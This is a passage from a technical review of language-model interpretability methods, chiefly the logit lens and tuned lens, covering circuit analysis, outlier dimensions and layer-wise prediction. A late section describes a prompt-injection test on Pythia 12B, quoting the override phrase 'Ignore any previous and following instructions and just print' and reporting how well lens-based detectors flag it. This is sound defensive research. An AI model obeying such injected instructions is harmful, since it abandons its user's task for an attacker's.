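The same paper also applied the output matrix to the whole residual stream at every layer, which is the logit lens, though the paper does not call it that. On 4,000 text fragments, the top token matched the model's final prediction about a third of the time in the bottom few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. The paper appeared four months after nostalgebraist's post but does not list it among its references, so the resemblance alone does not show that Geva and colleagues took the method from there.

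A second paper turned the idea into a general account of MLPs. In Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, the starting point is that adding m_i v_i to a hidden state multiplies each token's probability by

exp(m_i × (v_i · row of the token in W_U))

before softmax rescales the total to 1. In the toy model, the MLP's addition of (0, 1) multiplies "dog" by 2.72, leaves "cat" alone and multiplies "the" by 0.37. After rescaling, "dog" rises from 0.12 to 0.27. The product of the value and the token's row is the same for every text, so a researcher can rank the vocabulary by it once and see what the value promotes.

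Graduate students looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for each of 120 values from GPT-2 small and 160 from the Wikipedia model. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". The students could assign 37% of the GPT-2 tokens and 55% of the Wikipedia model's tokens to some concept. For random vectors of similar size, the figures were 16% and 23%.

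An MLP's complete output was much harder to interpret than the individual values that make it up. When common function words and punctuation did not count as concepts, the students could assign only 12% of the output's top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 20% in the Wikipedia model. The sum of many values may have no theme even if each value has one, which is a reason to split hidden states into parts.

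The 2020 paper had conjectured that an MLP might work by vetoing the current top token. The 2022 measurements suggested instead that tokens mostly lost first place because others overtook them. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten largest additions raised the logit of a token that was about to take and keep first place by 1.3 on average, with a maximum of 8.5. For tokens about to lose first place, the average change was close to zero.

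Geva and colleagues also tested whether the values' word lists predict their effect on generated text. They picked ten values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at a high level while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts known to provoke abusive text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten values chosen with an automatic toxicity score lowered it only to 52.7%, so reading the lists helped. The text also became somewhat less natural, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

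An appendix to the paper reports the layer at which the final answer ranks first and stays there for 10,000 texts, a large-sample count that the blog post lacked. In the Wikipedia model, this happened in the first half of the layers for 35% of the texts. In the 24-layer GPT-2, it happened in the first half for 12% and at the last layer for 34%. These results fit the post's observation that the answer usually ranks near the top by the middle of the network, but not the stronger idea that the answer is usually settled by then. The projections left out GPT-2's final normalisation, which could shift the figures. When the researchers normalised the values themselves, about 65% of the top tokens stayed the same.

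Geva and colleagues credit their own earlier paper for the idea of reading any layer as a distribution over tokens, and they again do not cite the post. Researchers are still interested in the values, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained specifically to split hidden states into readable features.

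### Reading weights without any text

The values are weights, so anyone can read them without running the model on a text. The same is possible for attention heads. At Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* for networks with at most two layers of attention and no MLPs. They described each head by two matrices. W_QK determines how strongly the head attends from one position to another, and W_OV determines what the head adds when it attends to a position.

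To read W_OV, one multiplies an input token's vector by the matrix, then multiplies the result by an output token's row of W_U. For each pair of tokens, this gives the amount by which attending to the input token raises the output token's logit. Suppose a head in the toy model with tied matrices swaps the two numbers in a vector. It turns "cat", (1, 0), into (0, 1), so attending to "cat" raises the logit of "dog" by 1.

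In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues extended this to all the attention and feed-forward weights of full-size models, mainly the 24-layer GPT-2. For each head they listed the token pairs with the highest scores. One head linked "East", "West" and "North" to "Middle". Another linked names such as "Anne" and "Elizabeth" to "woman" and "women". They hand-picked the heads shown in the paper from 384, so the examples show that some heads are readable but not how many.

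Their other experiments gave mixed results. They trained the top three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then decoded the changes in the weights into tokens. In the weights that respond to a hidden state, many changes decoded to words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". They found no such words in the weights that write into the residual stream, which they called curious, because the case for reading weights as tokens is strongest for those. One possible reason is that this model ended in a two-way classifier instead of the unembedding, so its training did not push the layers to write in the directions of tokens.

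They also connected the lower part of one GPT-2 to the top layers of another by translating hidden states into token scores and back. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy on film reviews, while the other eight did not do clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A common token space seems to carry some information between models, but not reliably.

Dar and colleagues cited the blog post in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, but later changed how they described it. In the first version, from September 2022, they wrote that Elhage and colleagues had proposed the residual stream view, and added in a footnote that "earlier mentions include" nostalgebraist. In a later version, they wrote that Elhage and colleagues had "popularized" the view, and in the footnote that it was "originally introduced in" the post. They still credited the papers by Geva and colleagues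 for the technique of projecting hidden states and values onto the vocabulary.

A full table of token pairs is unwieldy. For GPT-2, it has about 2.5 billion entries for each head. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black used a more compact description, the singular value decomposition. It rewrites a weight matrix as

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each term has a direction u that the matrix responds to, a direction v that it writes, and a strength σ. The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's W_OV has at most 64 terms. The unembedding turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Millidge and Black with noticing that these directions are often interpretable.

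The directions are not guaranteed to be meaningful, because the decomposition is purely algebraic. When two strengths are equal, any rotation of the two directions describes the matrix equally well. But the decomposition needs neither text nor training, and for that reason *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, returns to it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders.

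### The indirect-object circuit

Lists of promoted words suggest what a component could do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, combined such lists with experiments on the running model to find out what a component does in a particular prediction. *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

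They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

They then worked backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths that reach the logits without passing through another head. The replacement had a large effect for only a few heads in the last layers. Three of these heads normally pushed the logits towards the right name, and two pushed them away from it.

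Wang and colleagues next examined what these heads write by multiplying each head's output by the name's row of W_U, which is direct logit attribution without the normalisation. The more one of the three helpful heads attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They noted that leaving out the normalisation puts these scores on the wrong scale, but their attempts to account for it were complicated and gave similar results.

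Wang and colleagues also checked the weights by passing the vectors of many names through each head's W_OV and the unembedding, then counting how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for the three helpful heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads copy the name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.

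To explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues traced the influences further back. They found heads that detect the repeated name and others that pass this information on, so that the name movers attend less to that name. Direct logit attribution would have missed these heads because they have little direct effect on the logits and instead change where later heads attend.

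The complete circuit has 26 heads and still produced 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output was replaced by an average. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should make the model prefer the wrong name more often, and it did. An extra sentence about Mary raised the rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate with an extra sentence about John was 0.4%.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, however, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated, an effect later researchers call self-repair. A head can therefore contribute a large share of a logit even though removing it has little effect. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference,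 which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

*Interpretability in the Wild* takes its notation for attention heads from Elhage and colleagues and does not cite the blog post in its main text. The researchers released their code in a repository called Easy-Transformer, which was also the original name of TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's open-source library for inspecting a model's internal vectors. The paper's task became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because researchers can compare the results of new methods with the known circuit.

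### False examples in the prompt

One early study did use the logit lens by name, in its original form, on whole hidden states. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined what happens inside a model when the examples in its prompt are wrong. They cite nostalgebraist for the method and apply the model's complete final normalisation. Steinhardt had also worked on the indirect-object circuit. The paper came out in July 2023, after Belrose and colleagues had tried the experiment with the tuned lens.

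The prompts contained up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as news headlines with their topics, followed by a new case for the model to label. The example labels were either all correct or systematically swapped, with every sports story labelled "business", for instance. The researchers tested 11 models on 14 collections of text and read off the predicted label at each layer. They corrected for a model's general bias toward certain labels by comparing each label's probability with its typical value across the collection.

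In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were correct or incorrect. It then diverged, and for a given model the split came at about the same layer on nearly every task. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the datasets. After the split, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones, so stopping at an earlier layer would have given more accurate answers when the examples were incorrect.

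The lens leaves out everything the later layers add, so its reading after layer 16 is also what the model would output without those layers. The table shows the models' average accuracy, in percent, with and without their late layers.

| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
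| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The effect is large in GPT-J, where the early exit recovers about 10 of the 28 points lost to false labels. In the other two models, the gains are 2.7 and 0.9 points, each with a standard error of about 1.5. Halawi and colleagues report the same pattern in all 11 models, and in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) the reading at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 collections. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

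They suspected that late attention heads copy the false labels from the examples. Removing only the late heads of GPT-J helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs did almost nothing. They used a toy task to find the five heads that attended most selectively to the labels of similar examples. Removing these five heads shrank the gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average over the 14 real tasks, while removing five random heads hardly helped. When only half of the examples had false labels, the five heads accounted for only about 15% of the gap.

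To check that the heads promote false labels, they applied the lens to each head's output, a method they credit to Wang and colleagues. On average, the five heads favoured the false label over the true one by 6.5 logits, while random sets of heads averaged close to zero. But they normalised each head's output separately, which scales weak and strong outputs to the same size. The 6.5-logit average therefore shows which label the heads favour, and the removal experiment is better evidence of how much the heads matter.

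Halawi and colleagues also argued that a correct lens reading means more than a successful probe, because the lens finds information only in the directions the model uses to produce its answer. A later layer could still overwrite that information, as the late layers do here when the labels are false.

The early layers' resistance to false labels also has a limit. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in a test on film reviews, the early layers did no better than chance, because only the examples showed which letter meant a favourable review.

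## Why the logit lens fails on some models, and how the tuned lens corrects it

The false-example experiment works only on models whose middle layers the logit lens can decode. In March 2023, Belrose and colleagues pointed out that this excludes GPT-Neo and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, the open research collective that built GPT-Neo. They examined why the lens fails on such models and proposed the tuned lens, a trained version that works on them.

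### Unreadable layers and repeated inputs

On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens mostly gives nonsense, as the 2021 notebook had shown. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models, it gives ordinary tokens, but in more than half the layers its top guess is often the token the model has just read.

In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token dropped out of the top guesses after the first layer, so the blog post's most puzzling observation does not hold for next-token models in general. BLOOM's middle layers may already contain a prediction in a form that the logit lens decodes incorrectly, and the tuned lens did recover much better predictions from them. The difference between the models' logit lens results therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 starts predicting at once and BLOOM only in its last layers.

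A large constant offset in GPT-Neo's starting vectors may be part of the explanation. Forum users compared the starting vectors of different tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average over pairs of tokens was 0.225 in GPT-2 small but 0.96 in the smallest GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo's vectors had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11, so the part that differs between tokens had a length of only about 3. After one user subtracted the mean, the average similarity was close to zero.

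Such an offset in the rows of W_U doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because it adds the same amount to every token's logit, which softmax cancels. In a hidden state, it favours the same tokens whatever the text. One user reported that GPT-2's starting vectors decode to their own tokens, while GPT-Neo's always decode to the token with the longest vector. These measurements cover only the starting vectors, so they don't show whether the offset persists into the middle layers.

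### Bias towards certain tokens

Belrose and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-Neo's middle layers and measured it. They averaged the lens's distributions at one layer over all positions in a large body of text. The result, q_l(v), is the average probability that the lens gives to token v at layer l. Averaging the model's final distributions in the same way gives p(v). The lens is unbiased if the two averages agree for every token, and its bias is the KL divergence between them:

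bias_l = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q_l(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An unbiased lens can still be inaccurate. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 at one position, and the reverse at the next, while the lens gives each word 0.5 at both positions. The lens doesn't match the model's prediction at either position, but its bias is zero because its average probabilities equal the model's.

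In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the extended decoder, which keeps the last layer. A bias of 4 bits means that the tokens the model favours get, on a geometric average, only a sixteenth of the probability they should. Belrose and colleagues also compared the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 12 billion, and found that their average distributions differed by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent. A much weaker model can therefore have almost no bias relative to a stronger one, so poor early guesses alone don't explain the lens's bias.

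The bias also sets a minimum for the lens's average divergence from the model at single positions, because averaging two sets of distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

Belrose and colleagues argued that a biased series of readings cannot represent a rational agent updating its beliefs. If such an agent expects that tomorrow it will think rain more likely, it should already think so today. Its current probability must equal the probability it expects, on average, to hold later. Otherwise, someone who knows about the mismatch can offer it a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

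For example, suppose the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 0.01, but "the" makes up 5% of the text, as the final layer correctly predicts. At every position, a gambler buys a ticket that pays one dollar if the next token is "the", priced in dollars at the lens's probability. A thousand tickets cost about $10 and pay about $50, so the gambler can profit without reading the text.

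This is a good reason not to treat the lens's probabilities as the model's beliefs, but it does not show that the model is irrational. Training never requires the middle layers to encode probabilities in a form the lens can read, so the fault may lie in the decoding. Even an unbiased lens would not show that its readings are rational beliefs. If it gave "the" too much probability after verbs and too little after prepositions, the errors could cancel on average, but someone who knew the preceding word's part of speech could still profit by betting against the lens.

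The comparison with evidence is also loose, because the whole text is available before the first layer starts and the later layers only compute more from it. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to change its mind between layers, so the argument makes more sense for an agent that needs time to think.

### Outlier dimensions and drift

Both the bias and the unreadable layers could arise because the model encodes the same information differently at different depths. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift.

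Some of the differences come from a few dimensions of the vector whose values vary far more than the rest. Earlier researchers had named these rogue dimensions and found that removing one can badly damage a model. They are unevenly distributed over the layers, and in Pythia 12B two of them first appear at layer 4. If the unembedding relies on a rogue dimension that an earlier layer lacks, the lens may decode the whole state wrongly. An unusually large value also raises the standard deviation by which normalisation divides, which shrinks all the other values.

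*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examines what outlier dimensions do in the last layer. It defines them slightly differently, as dimensions whose values are among the most extreme 1% in the layer for at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Pythia 12B has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference. With only the 36 outliers kept, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the fragments. These dimensions mostly promote common words, and most of them are not outliers in earlier layers.

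This suggests one source of the lens's bias. Where these dimensions are still small, the lens would leave out the boost that common words get at the end. This is an inference, since Macocco and colleagues did not study the lens. It would not apply to every model, since removing the outliers lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points in OPT with 13 billion parameters and 0.4 points in Google's Gemma with 9 billion.

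Drift remains even without the outliers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together. They then compared the matrices of different layers:

similarity(C, D) = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (size of C × size of D)

The size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a toy model's states vary mainly in their first number, with a covariance matrix of [[4, 0], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. Rotating every state by 90 degrees changes the matrix to [[1, 0], [0, 4]], and the similarity between the two matrices is 8/17, or about 0.47.

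The two outlier dimensions dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them. Similarity then fell smoothly as the number of layers between two states grew. The final layer often differed sharply even from the layers just before it. This is a particular problem for the logit lens, which reads every state as if it came from the final layer. But covariance is only an indirect sign of drift. If a layer's states vary equally in all directions, rotating them leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but can still make the lens's readings wrong.

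### An offset and a matrix

The tuned lens corrects for these problems in two steps. The first replaces the zero that the logit lens uses for all the missing layers. If those layers add something far from zero on average, the unembedding receives a kind of vector that it never sees in normal use. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a constant vector b_l, which they learn separately for each layer:

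LogitLens_debiased(h_l) = LogitLens(h_l + b_l)

In the earlier two-layer toy model, the state after the first layer was (0.5, 1), and the lens gave "dog" a probability of 0.59. The second layer added (1.5, 0). If that layer adds the same vector for every text, setting b to (1.5, 0) turns the state into (2, 1), and the lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.73, as the model does.

A constant cannot undo a rotation, though. Suppose an earlier layer already holds the final state (2, 1), but turned by a right angle, so that it is stored as (-1, 2). The logit lens misreads it:

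| State | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, 2), as stored | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| (2, 1), turned back | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

Adding (3, -1) would repair this state. But if another text led to the final state (1, 2), the same layer would store it as (-2, 1), and the repair would be (3, 1). A single matrix repairs both. With A = [[0, 1], [-1, 0]],

A(-1, 2) = (0×(-1) + 1×2, -1×(-1) + 0×2) = (2, 1)

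The same multiplication turns (-2, 1) into (1, 2). The second step is therefore to learn a matrix A_l for each layer as well, which gives the full formula:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) the translator for layer l. It is an affine map, meaning a matrix followed by an offset. They use one because, according to the documentation for the accompanying *Tuned Lens* software from the research organisations FAR and EleutherAI, the representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". The matrix can undo rotations and stretches, and the offset can undo shifts. If an outlier dimension is ten times too large at some layer, the matrix can divide it by ten.

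The documentation describes the result as the best prediction from a middle state. More precisely, it is the best prediction that training can find using an affine map. A translator can't bring in information from other positions, as attention does, or reproduce the non-linear computation of the skipped MLPs.

Drift also affects attempts to read a model's weights as tokens. In *william s s shortform*, a forum user who had talked to one of the tuned lens's developers warned that vectors from different layers may not be directly comparable, and suggested using the tuned lens's maps to translate weights between layers. This would also require maps trained to recover the input token, because the tuned lens learns only what helps predict the output.

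### Training the translators

For each layer, training looks for the matrix and offset that minimise the average KL divergence of the model's final distribution from the tuned lens's reading:

average of KL(final prediction ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l))

The model stays frozen. Each translator is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the next word in the text, which guards against the problem that Hewitt and Liang had raised with probes. A translator trained on the actual next words could learn any pattern in the text, including patterns the model had not learned. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 in a context where the text always continues with "dog". A translator trained on the text could learn to output "dog", which would make it look as if the middle layers held information missing from the model's own predictions. A translator trained on the model's output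 does best by giving "cat" a probability of 0.73.

The translator may still reach the answer differently from the model. In the rotation example, (-1, 2) might be "cat" in rotated form, but it might also be "dog", an intermediate result that later layers regularly replace with "cat". Training would find the same matrix in both cases, because the translator is trained only to match the final prediction. The logit lens would show "dog" in both cases, which would be correct only in the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among the tuned lens's limitations that a translator may hide intermediate steps and give readings that merely resemble the final output.

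Each translator starts as the identity, a map that leaves the state unchanged, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million in total. Where they could, they used text held back from the model's original training. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, which had none available, they used the validation portion of the Pile, a large public text collection. A member of the OPT team helped them train on OPT's unpublished validation text. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Belrose and colleagues released trained lenses for commonly used models.

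The translators do not seem to depend much on the details of this procedure. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes translators for Pythia trained on a different text collection and with a different optimisation method. It reports that a score based on their readings correlated layer by layer with the same score from EleutherAI's published lens, at 0.94 to 0.99.

The tuned lens takes little compute to train, partly because it keeps the model's own unembedding. Alain and Bengio had trained a new classifier for each layer, which in a language model would need a row for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2, that would be 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million numbers per layer and 3.9 billion across all 48 layers, more than twice the size of the model. A translator's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million, which makes about 123 million for all the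 layers. The difference is larger for models with a bigger vocabulary, such as BLOOM, which has over 250,000 tokens. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembeddings needed many more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity.

### Perplexity across model families

Belrose and colleagues evaluated each model on about 16.4 million tokens not used to train the translators. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family they tested: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, perplexity was lower throughout the network and varied less between models. The tuned lens also substantially reduced the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave interpretable predictions from the model's early layers. Belrose and colleagues left out one OPT model because it normalises after each block of computation, and both lenses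 are meant for models that normalise before each block.

For GPT-Neo, the researchers kept the model's last layer as part of the decoder, so that layer may account for some of the results. They tested BLOOM with 560 million parameters both with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens in both cases. The translators therefore improve the predictions beyond what the extra layer provides.

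Some improvement was expected, since the logit lens is one of the settings that training can choose, and the tuned lens should do worse only if training goes wrong. The more informative result is that an affine map was enough to get sensible predictions from layers where the logit lens had produced gibberish. Those layers must already have contained much of the information needed for the prediction, in a fairly simple form.

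The tuned lens's perplexity also tended to fall from each layer to the next, which Belrose and colleagues considered consistent with their view that the layers gradually refine a prediction. A forum commenter objected that other kinds of network would produce the same curve. For example, an image network may detect lines first, then curves, then eyes and finally faces. Faces are better evidence than lines of what the picture shows, so a separate lens for each layer would become more accurate at later layers even if only the last layer held a prediction. The commenter thought a better test would be whether a single lens works for every layer.

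Belrose and colleagues had run a version of that test on Pythia 12B by using each layer's translator on the other layers and measuring how much the loss increased. The increase was usually small for nearby layers and larger for distant ones. It was also larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation -0.78), so the drift they had measured affects how well a lens decodes a layer. The results support gradual refinement among neighbouring layers but don't show that the whole network uses one unchanging format.

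More direct evidence comes from repeating the measurements of Jastrzębski and colleagues on a transformer. Every layer of Pythia 6.9B added a vector that pointed against the loss gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in magnitude, but it was far stronger than chance would produce between vectors with so many dimensions. Deleting any one layer except the first barely raised the model's perplexity. This suggests that most single layers make small changes, but a small change in loss does not by itself prove that the model is revising a guess at the next word.

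Later studies found that the correction matters more for some models and purposes than others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to a tuned lens significantly changed its results on yes-or-no questions, though this exploratory check used only 100 test prompts and one random starting point. The tuned lens made a larger difference in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. For geography questions on Alibaba's Qwen, it raised the lens-based score at the last layer from 0.002 to 0.576. On Gemma, it raised the score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698 but did not fix a similar anomaly at the final layer.

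The logit lens was still better for choosing which layer to steer. Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards a chosen answer, and it works better at some layers than others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested steering at all 26 layers of a small Gemma model on five kinds of task, and checked whether each lens could identify the best layer. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of the five. The tuned lens did so only for geography, and on analogies, steering at the layer it picked had just 8% of the effect of steering at the best one. The paper attributes this to steering acting on the untranslated hidden state, which the logit lens also reads.

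## How the tuned lens was tested, and the parallel method of March 2023

A tuned lens can have low perplexity even if its translators rely on information, such as a correlation in the hidden states, that no later layer uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues altered hidden states and compared the effect on the lens's output with the effect on the model's output.

### Removing the directions the lens relies on

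Causal basis extraction looks for the directions in a hidden state that matter most to the lens. It measures the influence of a direction v by removing it and seeing how much the lens's output changes:

influence(v) = average of KL(lens output ‖ lens output without v)

A search first finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to that one, then the most influential at right angles to both, and so on. A complete search takes a lot of computing because it needs as many directions per layer as the hidden state has numbers.

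To remove a direction, Belrose and colleagues set the hidden state's value along it to the average over the dataset, because setting it to zero can mislead. Suppose one number in the hidden state is about 10 for every text. It carries no information about the text, but later layers may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero would disrupt the output and make the direction look important, while setting it to the average would leave it at about 10.

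They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A spurious correlation would have produced directions with a large effect on the lens but only a small one on the model, and they found none.

Directions that the lens hardly uses also affected the model, always by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that attention carries information to later positions, while the lens reads each position separately. The lens therefore relies on directions the model uses, but does not account for everything the model does with the state.

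KL divergence measures only the size of a change. If removing a direction changed the lens's prediction from "cat" to "dog" and the model's from "cat" to "the", both changes would count as large. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran another test, stimulus-response alignment, to see whether the lens and the model change in the same way.

For this test they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from a randomly chosen other text. Such values are more typical of what the model normally processes than zeros would be. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. The alignment between them works out as a weighted correlation over the vocabulary:

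alignment = Σ w_t s_t r_t / √(Σ w_t s_t² × Σ w_t r_t²)

Here s_t is the change for token t in the lens and r_t is the change in the model, each minus the weighted average change. The weight w_t is the probability the model originally gave the token, so low-probability tokens contribute little.

Suppose the toy model originally predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.73, and the replacement raises the lens's logit for "cat" by 1. If the model's logit for "cat" rises by 0.5, the alignment is 1, because alignment depends on the pattern of the changes, not their size. If the model's logit for "dog" rises instead, the alignment is -0.99.

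In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher at later layers, where less computation remains between the state and the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This comparison is inexact because the researchers tested each lens on its own ten directions.

The two tests are good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model uses, at least in these small models, but they do not show that a middle layer already holds the prediction. In the earlier rotation example, the stored state (-1, 2) could be a rotated "cat" or a "dog" that later layers turn into "cat". Replacing it with (-2, 1) changes both the final answer and the tuned lens's reading to "dog" in either case, so both tests would give the same result. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, similarly describe lenses as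 observational tools that do not establish causal mechanisms by themselves.

### False examples and prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment with false examples on models that the logit lens cannot read: BLOOM with 560 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. On SICK, a test of how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy with false examples peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer of all three models, then fell to chance by the last layer. For most models and tasks, some earlier layer did better than the final one. The pattern Halawi and colleagues had found therefore also occurs in models that the logit lens cannot read.

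This result led the researchers to ask whether unusual inputs in general leave a recognisable trace in the prediction trajectory. They tested this on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to make it disobey its user. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with and without an added message that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions and just print" and ended with a wrong answer.

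At each layer, they recorded the log-probability the lens gave to each possible answer. They passed these numbers to standard outlier-detection programs fitted only to normal prompts. The baseline measured how far the hidden state at the middle layer lay from the states for normal prompts, without using a lens, and adjusted for some directions varying more than others.

The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Both lens columns use the local outlier factor, an algorithm that compares how isolated a prompt is with how isolated its neighbours are. The last column shows how far the attack lowered the model's accuracy.

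| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
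| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The simpler baseline matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks. The experiment shows that prompt injections change the trajectory, but it gives little reason to prefer a lens for detecting them. Belrose and colleagues suggested combining the methods, because the baseline uses the full hidden state at one layer and the lens uses a few numbers from every layer.

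The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens also depends on the program used to detect outliers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tuned lens scored 1.00 and the logit lens 0.61 with one program. With another, the isolation forest, they scored 0.99 and 0.89. Since every attack used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer, the experiment doesn't show how often harmless but unusual prompts would cause false alarms.

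Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the test on models ranging from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Their lenses restrict each translator's matrix to the identity plus a correction with far fewer adjustable numbers. On the five tasks where the original tuned lens had been nearly perfect, the average AUROC was 0.997 at every model size. Scores were still lower on the harder tasks. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens scored 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens.

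### When an answer settles

Early-exit systems such as DeeBERT are based on the assumption that easy questions need fewer layers. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to test this assumption in models not trained for early exit. They defined the prediction depth of a question as the number of layers after which the top guess stops changing. In the two-layer toy model, the guesses are "the", "dog" and finally "cat", so the prediction depth is 2.

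The researchers compared prediction depth with how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. Pythia 12B came with 143 copies saved at even intervals during training. For each question, they found the earliest copy from which the answer no longer changed, then calculated the rank correlation between that copy's position in training and the prediction depth in the finished model.

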